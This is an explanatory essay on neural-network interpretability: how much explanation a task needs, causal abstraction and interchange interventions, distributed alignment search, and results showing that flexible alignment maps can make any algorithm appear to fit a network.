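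In photographs, sound, text and surface meshes, a single input value means almost nothing on its own. For example, you can't tell from the brightness of one pixel whether a photograph contains a cat. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify each decision by comparing patches of the picture with patches from known examples, and these are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at tasks such as identifying bird species. But a conventional deep network still determines which patches count as similar, so that part of the process remains opaque. For language, no known simple model comes anywhere near the performance of a large network.

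Drag lies between the two. An engineer could reduce each car to a dozen measurements, such as its length, height and rear-window angle, and fit a short formula to them. If the formula predicted drag nearly as well as the network, Rudin would be right about this case and there would be no need to explain 2.49 million parameters. If the formula did much worse, the network would be using information about the shape that the measurements leave out, and that would be the part worth explaining.

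## How much explanation a task requires

Vinuesa and colleagues recommend explaining only what matters for a task, but they don't say how to tell what matters. One way is to treat an explanation as the answer to a question. Four choices fix the question: which behaviour to explain, which inputs to cover, which interventions to allow, and how much error to tolerate. An explanation is sufficient if

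$$|b(x,i) - e(x,i)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and } i \in I$$

where *b* is the model's behaviour when someone starts from input *x* and makes the change *i*, *e* is the behaviour a person would predict from the explanation, *X* is the set of inputs, *I* the set of allowed interventions and ε the tolerated error. A detail of the model is relevant to the task if leaving it out would break this condition.

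### A rule about car tails

Suppose that when an engineer lengthens a saloon's tail by *t* centimetres, the drag network's estimate changes by −0.001*t* + 0.00002*t*². Someone who has noticed only the first term has the simple rule that each extra centimetre lowers the estimate by 0.001.

| Extra tail | Change in the network's estimate | Change by the rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | −0.0045 | −0.005 | 0.0005 |
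| 10 cm | −0.008 | −0.010 | 0.002 |
| 30 cm | −0.012 | −0.030 | 0.018 |
| 60 cm | +0.012 | −0.060 | 0.072 |

The rule gets the direction of the change right for every extension below 50 cm, so an engineer who only needs to explain the direction can ignore the second term. The second term matters at much shorter extensions if the engineer also needs to explain the size of the change. The network's treatment of the wing mirrors is irrelevant to both, provided it adds the same amount of drag before and after the change, but it would be relevant to explaining the car's total drag.

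The rule works up to 10 cm with an error tolerance of 0.002, but only up to 7 cm with a tolerance of 0.001. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim to this effect: there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that someone must choose how to measure precision. A rule with a tiny average error can be badly wrong about one rare body shape, so it may meet the tolerance on average but not in the worst case.

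If more interventions are allowed, the rule can get even the direction of the effect wrong, as it does at 60 cm. If engineers may also alter the network, for instance by rounding its parameters to run it on a cheaper chip, even the whole curve is not enough, because it doesn't show which parameters produce it. The explanation needed also depends on the inputs. If the same extension has half the effect on estate cars, an explanation that covers both saloons and estates has to mention body style. Body style can't account for any difference among saloons alone, since they all share it.

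These choices depend on people's aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention crude control of a model, guarantees about its performance and scientific curiosity, which call for different amounts of detail. But once people have made these choices, they can't leave out a relevant detail just because it is awkward.

### Levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision in animals and machines, distinguished three levels of description in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why that suits its purpose. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the hardware. A supermarket till, one of Marr's examples, adds up prices, which suits shopping because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its hardware might be cogs or transistors.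 Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know nearly everything about the implementation of neural networks, which consists of matrix multiplications on chips, but lack descriptions at the other two levels.

Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches Marr's levels to the people who ask about a system. His example is a model that a bank uses to assess credit risk. The teller who enters the data needs to know *what* the system takes in and returns, such as whether the year comes first in a date of birth. An examiner looking for discrimination wants to know *why* a score is high, which may be because the model has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. An engineer removing that association needs to know *how* the model gets from the application to the score. Questions about *where* in the hardware this happens belong to the implementation level.

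Zednik concludes that several of these people don't need to look inside the model. Zednik is right that their questions aren't about the model's internals, but they may still need to look inside to answer them. An examiner could change the birthplace on an application, see the same score, and miss that the model uses the home address as a stand-in for birthplace.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* draws a different distinction, between three kinds of transparency in scientific software. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists using two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, knew which model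 they were computing but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Reading the code would not reveal that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in a balloon-borne telescope.

Neural networks usually lack functional transparency. Run transparency is easier to achieve, but also easy to forget. If a colleague exports a mesh in millimetres and the network expects metres, the absurd estimate comes from the units in the file, and studying the network's circuits won't help explain it.

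Creel thinks that removing opacity completely requires all three kinds, but that one can be enough for a particular goal. This supports Vinuesa and colleagues' view, as long as people pick the right kind for the goal.

### How specific a cause should be

More detail does not always make an explanation better. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the standard example in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Because the triangle was scarlet" is more precise than "because it was red", but it wrongly suggests that the shade mattered, when the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle.

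James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, calls this principle proportionality. A description of a cause should include the differences that would change the effect and leave out those that wouldn't. If the drag network responds to the volume of a car's tail, regardless of how that volume is distributed, then "the tail got bigger" is a better explanation than a list of the 3,000 facets that moved. Likewise, a list of exact activations is too specific if many other patterns of activation would have produced the same estimate.

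Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lets practical considerations and the interests of the people involved decide how far down to describe a mechanism. Proportionality limits this freedom, because people's interests can determine which question to ask but not what causes the effect. For example, they don't change the fact that a pigeon trained to peck at red objects responds to red.

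However, proportionality can't determine the right level of description until somebody has specified the possible interventions. If a trainer only ever shows the pigeon scarlet or blue cards, "scarlet" and "red" apply to the same cards and predict its pecking equally well.

It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the result. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can foresee its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Vinuesa and colleagues rely on a view of this kind. By this standard, an engineer understands how the drag network treats tails if they can look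 at a sketch of a new tail and predict whether the drag estimate will rise or fall. Whether an explanation makes this possible depends partly on who receives it, since an aerodynamicist can draw conclusions from "the flow separates later" that an accountant can't.

### A lookup table that passes every test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher of mind Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. He argued that such a machine could converse like a person without being intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

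Two addition programs provide a smaller test of the ideas above. One adds whole numbers by the school method of carrying digits. The other stores the answers for all one million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They agree on every one of those pairs.

The programs are the same at Marr's computational level, since both add, but they use different algorithms, which functional transparency would reveal. Someone who can add and only wants to know what either program returns for 123 + 456 doesn't need to know the algorithm, because "it adds" is specific enough to predict the answer. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes a similar point about factorials. A computer can find 7! by setting up a chain of multiplications and then working back through it, or by keeping a running product. A climate scientist whose model uses the number doesn't have to know which method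 the computer used, but an engineer who wants to stop the calculation halfway and inspect it does, because only the running product lets them track the calculation's state throughout.

The two adding programs behave differently when given numbers outside the million pairs or when someone changes the programs. The table has no entry for 1,000 + 1. Corrupting one entry in the table makes one sum wrong, whereas stopping the other program from carrying from the units to the tens makes 450,000 of the million sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more.

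The mechanism also affects how much an auditor can learn from a test. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 of the million pairs at random. The auditor is practically certain to notice a broken carrying step, but has only a 1% chance of noticing a single wrong entry in the table. An auditor who finds no errors can therefore infer much more about the untested pairs if they know that the program carries digits. Extending test results to untested inputs always requires some assumption about the mechanism.

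Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The school method is behaviourally faithful to the table but not explanatorily faithful. Causal abstraction, the formal theory of when a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions, makes explanatory faithfulness testable.

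Trained networks probably fall between the two programs. If an engineer described cars by a dozen measurements with ten possible values each, there would be a trillion combinations. A network with 2.49 million parameters can't store a separate answer for each, so it has to exploit regularities to do well across them. It could still have memorised some of the cars in its training set.

A summary of behaviour is enough when the question concerns inputs like those tested and nobody will alter the model. It can show a designer which of two tails gets the lower estimate, or a loan applicant which change would have led to approval. People usually need to understand the mechanism if they want to repair a fault or predict what retraining will do.

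They may also need it for unfamiliar inputs. Kästner and Crook argue this in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution map highlighting the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. But researchers looking inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to foresee it. One test with a paper label would have revealed the mistake, but someone would first need a good reason to run that test, such as knowing about those neurons.

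### Disputes about looking inside

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think it is a mistake to try to explain large models from their small parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can use might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller in the first place. A short explanation leaves out the edge cases, where the danger often lies.

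Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the poor record of attempts to explain models by their parts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with high-level patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can detect and adjust.

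The argument about terabytes and Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models both have less force when the explanation has a narrow scope. Sciences of complex systems do study parts. Biologists divide a function into sub-functions, find out what performs each one, and intervene to check. Kästner and Crook take their method from biology and allow the "parts" to be patterns spread over many neurons, so in practice their approach is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that is right about 99% of inputs may be no use to a regulator worried about the other 1%.

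Researchers who do look inside a model might find nothing that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of concepts that a machine uses but people don't understand. People may be able to learn some of them with good teaching. Others, called alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability presupposes that alien concepts play little part in what models do. The strong version of their "principle of explanatory optimism" is that people could understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that people could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, and they invite others to prove or refute them.

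A researcher with a narrow task needs less optimism than this. To explain how a language model closes quotation marks, only the concepts in that circuit need to be intelligible. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood without first establishing that they could understand the brain. Researchers may also be able to answer some questions that involve an alien concept. An engineer might learn that some nameless activation rises with tail length and lowers the drag estimate, and find that useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly reply that the engineer has a rule of thumb about the concept, not an understanding of it. They might add that the most important questions about very capable models could be the ones that involve alien concepts.

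Sullivan's concern is with scientists who want to understand the world, and she doubts that opacity is their main obstacle. She blames link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is a sign of cancer.
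- One predicts diseases from medical records. Why many of the patterns it finds go with disease is still unknown.
- One guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it partly tracks grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The first gives the most understanding and the last the least. Since their opacity is the same, Sullivan attributes the difference to the link.

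The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity is irrelevant, because opacity doesn't vary in it. Testing that would require comparing, for example, two skin-cancer networks that researchers understand to different degrees. Establishing the link may also require some knowledge of the model. Doctors' knowledge of moles is relevant only if the network bases its classification on the mole rather than on a ruler that someone placed beside the suspicious ones.

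Sullivan thinks saliency maps, a kind of attribution map for images, can provide enough knowledge of this kind. But Hendrycks and Hiscott describe an experiment in which such maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Sullivan is still right that understanding a model is not enough, for the reason Oh and Jin gave.

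In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects to the word "explanation". He is answering philosophers who hold that science can explain neural networks however complex they are. He thinks their claim is trivially true if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, but false if it is a true account that somebody can always give. One could try to deduce an output from a list of all the network's weights, but such a list is not a general law, and nobody can understand how the weights relate to the input. He adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well.

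This last argument fails because the developers have one particular network in a file and can read and change every number in it, even though many other networks could have fitted the data. Gao and colleagues did so with their small language models, and correctly predicted that one would close too few brackets after a long list. By any ordinary standard, they had a true explanation of that mistake. Páez makes a stronger point about the complete list of weights, which could be accurate in every entry without helping its reader understand the model.

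He prefers to speak of understanding, and to judge it by whether people can use it successfully. People understand a system if they can work out what would have happened if things had been different, or can repair, improve or even game the system. This standard fits the idea of a task, and researchers can test it. But people can succeed in familiar cases with a false account. Anyone who believed that the lookup table was carrying digits would predict all of its million answers correctly.

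## Mechanisms: when a simple algorithm explains a network

The adding program and the lookup table give the same answers, but only the program has a carry. If an engineer forced the carry to be 1, a sum without a carry would come out ten too high. Causal abstraction applies this kind of test to neural networks. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and states which activations correspond to each of its variables. The researcher then changes a variable and the corresponding activations in matching ways, and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond alike.

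### Swapping one variable

Researchers often try out the method on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives four items and must compute (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), which is true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and then compares them.

An interchange intervention runs an algorithm on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input, the source. For example, suppose the base is (a, a, b, c) and the source is (d, e, f, f). Only the left pair is equal in the base, and only the right pair is equal in the source, so the algorithm answers false for both. Running it on the base with the source's value for "left pair equal" makes both variables false. They then agree, so the algorithm answers true. Since neither input gives true by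 itself, a network can't pass this test by copying the source's answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to carry out the same swap by hand. In a version adapted from theirs, the items are zeros and ones, and the first layer has four activations:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

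The sum *L* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the gap between the left pair, and *R* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the gap between the right pair. The later layers compute

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|L-R|-0.99(L+R)\big)$$

and the network's answer is true when *y* is 0. (With a weight of 1 in place of 0.99, *y* would be 0 for every input.)

| Run | First-layer activations | *L* | *R* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
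| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |

The network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A researcher who had guessed that *h*₁ alone stored "left pair equal" would have discovered the mistake, because *h*₁ is 0 in both runs and swapping it changes nothing.

The general definition needs two translations. A state map τ turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Here it translates *h*₁ = *h*₂ as "left pair equal". An intervention map ω turns a change to the network into a change to the algorithm, so that setting (*h*₁, *h*₂) to (0, 1) becomes setting "left pair equal" to false. The algorithm *A* abstracts the network *N* if

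$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention *i*, where *N*ᵢ is the network after that intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction is a stricter version that assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of network variables. These sets cannot overlap, but some network variables can go unused. The small network meets this condition, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ for the left pair and *h*₃ and *h*₄ for the right.

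### Scoring an explanation

Large networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

The score is an estimate from a sample, so it has a margin of error. It also needs a baseline. If each pair is equal in half of the inputs, swapping "left pair equal" changes the algorithm's answer half of the time, so a researcher who swapped activations that had no effect would still score 50%.

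A network can solve its task perfectly and still score badly on how well a proposed algorithm explains it. Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. With the inputs 1, 3, 5 the intermediate sum is 4, and with 4, 5, 6 it is 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second should change the output from 9 to 14. If no part of the network behaves this way, the hypothesis is wrong, even though the network's answers may all be correct.

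The drag network would need a slightly different score because its output is a continuous number. Suppose an engineer thinks the network adds a contribution from the front of the car to one from the rear. For a saloon these are 0.20 and 0.08, totalling 0.28, and for a hatchback they are 0.19 and 0.13, totalling 0.32. Importing the hatchback's rear contribution into the saloon should give 0.33, which is neither car's drag. The engineer would have to decide in advance whether an output of 0.32 or 0.35 was close enough to 0.33.

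### Variables spread over many units

In the small network, each variable has two activations to itself. In a trained network a variable may be spread over a whole layer, and a rotation can mix it with others without changing any output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation that separates them again. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions *k*, and the method learns a rotation *R*. Each swap then has three steps: rotate the activations of both runs, replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. As a formula,

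$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(M R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} + (I-M)R\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where *M* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero. The network then continues its calculation from **h**_new.

Training keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts only *R*, by gradient descent, so that the network's output after each swap comes closer to the algorithm's prediction. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that were not used in training. The rotation serves as the alignment map, the function that specifies which part of the activations corresponds to which variable.

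This makes the search practical, because nobody could test every group of neurons in a large layer. But the method optimises the same quantity that it later measures. It looks for a rotation that makes the network behave like the algorithm, and that rotation may not reveal how the network normally works.

Developers can also reverse the procedure by fixing the alignment and training the network. In interchange intervention training, which Stanford AI Lab describes, a network learns to give both the right answer on ordinary inputs and the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap. In the example above, the adding network would have to output 14. Developers who are able to retrain a network can use this method to build in a mechanism they need.

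### Prices, and unfamiliar inputs

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) described an early application to a large language model in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They gave it an amount and a price range and told it to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. They compared several algorithms, including one that checks the two limits separately and one that measures the distance from the middle of the range.

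The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they respond differently to swaps. Suppose the range is $3 to $6 and the amount is $8. The amount is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is no. If a researcher swaps in the value of "below the upper limit" from an input where it is true, the first algorithm's answer changes to yes. The second algorithm has no such variable to swap. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca uses two true-or-false variables, one for each limit, and found that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. They used a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap, which made the search feasible in such a large model.

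In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a question that matters more for certification, namely whether internal variables could predict if a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. They tried two methods. One checks whether swapping a key variable has its expected effect on the new input, which would suggest that the mechanism is still in use. The other predicts from the variable's value whether the answer will be right. Across tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions, both methods predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than methods using internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

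This is good evidence that people can learn something from a mechanism that they can't learn from past test scores. But the evidence doesn't cover every unfamiliar input, because the researchers had to choose which changes to test. A regulator would also want to know how the model fails, and someone can predict that an answer will be wrong without knowing what the model will output instead.

### Where an explanation holds

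An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a way to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They draw a graph with one point for each input the model answers correctly, and connect two points if swaps between those inputs succeed in both directions. Then they search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

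They first tried this on GPT-2 small, an old language model, after training it to compute (*p* and *q*) or *r*, where each letter stands for a simple comparison between symbols. The trained model was right 99.7% of the time. DAS seemed to find the final answer at one place in the seventh layer, with an IIA of about 78%. The graph divided the inputs into two groups, according to whether "*p* and *q*" was true or false. Swaps mostly succeeded within each group but failed much more often between them. When "*p* and *q*" is false, the answer is simply *r*, so a location that held only *r* could look as if it held the answer. Li and colleagues then added "*p* and *q*" to the algorithm as a separate variable, searched for it, and repeated the diagnosis until they had the whole formula.

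The second case used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to answer a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were connected. The successes were concentrated on the first three statements and the last, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the six in between. A rule based on position alone picked out inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features raised this to 98%. Users can therefore tell when to trust the explanation, which they could not do from an average over all ten positions.

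The third case shows a weakness in the method. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the graph contained a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But importing "English" from London into New York should change nothing, so a part of the network that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to isolate language. Anyone who uses such groups should check that they include swaps that should change the answer. The positions of the statements pass that check, since the first and last statements have different answers.

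This kind of result is more useful for Vinuesa and colleagues' proposal than a single score, because it shows which inputs a partial explanation holds for.

### When the map does the computing

All these results depend on the alignment map, and a map with enough freedom can supply the mechanism the researcher is looking for. When discussing how to redescribe a system in different variables, Geiger and colleagues give an example in which very little freedom is enough.

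Suppose a network for the equality task stores two values at some layer: whether the left pair is equal, and the final answer. The later layers only pass the answer on. We can replace the second value with a new one that is true when the two stored values agree. Because the answer is true exactly when the pairs are both equal or both unequal, the new value is whether the right pair is equal. The recoding loses no information, since comparing the two recoded values gives back the answer.

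We can repeat the earlier swap in this code. For the base (a, a, b, c), "left pair equal" is true and "right pair equal" is false. The swap imports false for the left pair, so both values become false. When the alignment map converts the result back to the network's own code, it compares the two values and, because they match, writes true where the network stores its answer. The network then outputs true, as the two-variable algorithm predicts, even though the alignment map made the comparison and no later layer did.

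Philosophers faced a similar problem decades before researchers applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Under an early proposal, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Geiger and colleagues recount that many philosophers came to see this condition as too easy to meet because of a series of "triviality arguments", and looked for stricter ones.

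### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the corresponding result for causal abstraction. If alignment maps may be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it. The theorem concerns swaps that import values from real inputs, which are the ones researchers use in practice, and it rests on five assumptions:

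- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, and of digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
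- The network solves the task.

None of these is far-fetched. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random starting parameters satisfy the second with probability one. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold well enough in practice.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can give each pattern a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the input. The real numbers are uncountable, so they provide enough labels for the countably many inputs. One can then read any variable of any algorithm from any coordinate by working out what the algorithm would compute for the input that coordinate identifies.

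Without a swap, the map turns the code back into the original activations and the network gives its usual correct answer. A swap creates a code that normally never occurs, with, say, one coordinate from (d, e, f, f) and the rest from (a, a, b, c). The map can send such a code anywhere. The coordinates identify which inputs were combined and therefore what the algorithm would answer, which here is true. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output true. The map sends the code to some of these that it has not already used, so the test succeeds.

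So the network contributes little beyond a distinct label for each input and a way to produce each output. Constructing such a map would require complete knowledge of the network and of every possible input. The theorem establishes that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. For the equality task, they trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons, which answered over 99% of inputs correctly. With rotations as alignment maps, the two-variable algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, as an earlier study had found. This pattern seemed to show where the network stores its variables. But with a reversible neural network as the map, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, and the pattern disappeared. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even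 on untrained networks with random parameters.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two people named. Of the four model sizes tested, only the larger two, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for untrained, random versions of all four. These untrained models do not satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the proof does not apply.

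However, another algorithm for the equality task, which stores the first item until the end, had an IIA near 50% with every map tested. When the map network was trained to fit this algorithm, its training accuracy was over 99% with 1,000 examples but no higher than 55% with 1.28 million. The network was probably too small to represent the complicated function described in the proof.

An experiment in the paper's appendix seems to me the most damaging, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network had been trained to use. They took two algorithms for the same logical formula. One computes "*p* and *q*" and "*q* and *r*", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "*p* or *r*", then checks whether *q* is also true. They trained one network to use the first algorithm, in the manner of interchange intervention training, and another to use the second. With rotations, the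 first algorithm fitted the first network perfectly at the layer where they had installed it, while the second algorithm reached only about 75%. In the second network, the second algorithm fitted perfectly and the first reached about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly, so the fit no longer distinguished the two networks.

Researchers thus face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only rotations or other linear maps, they may miss mechanisms that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence of a mechanism. They also have no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes, because they can't say how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

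### Several explanations for one network

A narrower class of maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it.

Some of this is harmless. An algorithm with one intermediate step may just summarise another with three, as "it adds" summarises the school method of addition. A network may also do the same calculation in two places, and then both locations are correct.

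It is a problem when the algorithms are rivals. The formula GPT-2 small learned, (*p* and *q*) or *r*, always gives the same answer as (*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*). Suppose *p*, *q* and *r* are all false, and an engineer forces the first intermediate variable to be true. This variable is "*p* and *q*" in the first algorithm and "*p* or *r*" in the second. The first algorithm then returns true, since "*p* and *q*" is enough by itself, but the second returns false because "*q* or *r*" is still false. An engineer who based a repair on the wrong algorithm would get the opposite of the intended effect. A good score for one algorithm is therefore a reason to test its rivals before dismissing them.

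*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) shows how a swap can mislead even when the map is a plain rotation. For example, one activation might be 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. A second activation would change the output if it moved, but it is 0 for every input. Neither carries the property to the output. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them, from a source with activations (1, 0) into a base with (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second activation has moved, so the output now changes in step with the property, through a path that the network never uses.

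Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction that doesn't affect later layers isn't a fault in itself. A network may store a real variable along a diagonal, and any diagonal can have a component in such a direction. So the geometry of a swap isn't enough to distinguish illusions from real mechanisms.

### Restricting the map

The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The experiments with installed algorithms support this, since rotations distinguished the two algorithms when more powerful maps could not. But the restriction relies on networks encoding variables linearly, which they don't always do. Studies have found networks that represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Rotations can still be used for a circle, by swapping the whole plane in which it lies. They may not work for some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one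 item at a time and can store it in a way that no linear map separates.

Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generalises the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. A language model must distinguish singular from plural subjects to choose between "is" and "are". It may also record the subject's gender, which is irrelevant to that choice. Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd hypothesis that gender decides the verb, so that the model would write "the man is" but "the woman are".

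A numerical example shows how a linear map can make this hypothesis pass. Let *g* be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let *n* be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). With a rotation, a swap along one direction can raise *n* from −1 to at most 0, which leaves the verb undecided. A linear map that keeps *g* but replaces *n* with *n* − *g* encodes "the man" as (−1, 0) and "the woman" as (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0). Translating back means adding *g* to the second coordinate, which gives (1, 1). The model now treats the subject as plural, and gender appears to control the verb. A rotation could also have this effect if *g* were −3 and 3, because the swap could then raise *n* to 2.

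Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, whether or not the network connects the two directions. They then find such maps in Pythia-1b, using only a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates.

Their other case is more worrying because its hypothesis is sensible, whereas nobody would believe that gender controls verbs, so that case does little harm. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for the carried 1, as people do. If so, replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly freer map succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions it had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1%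 to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, as they sometimes do. But the researchers could also use the same signal to make the model add amounts other than ten, which a real carry should never do.

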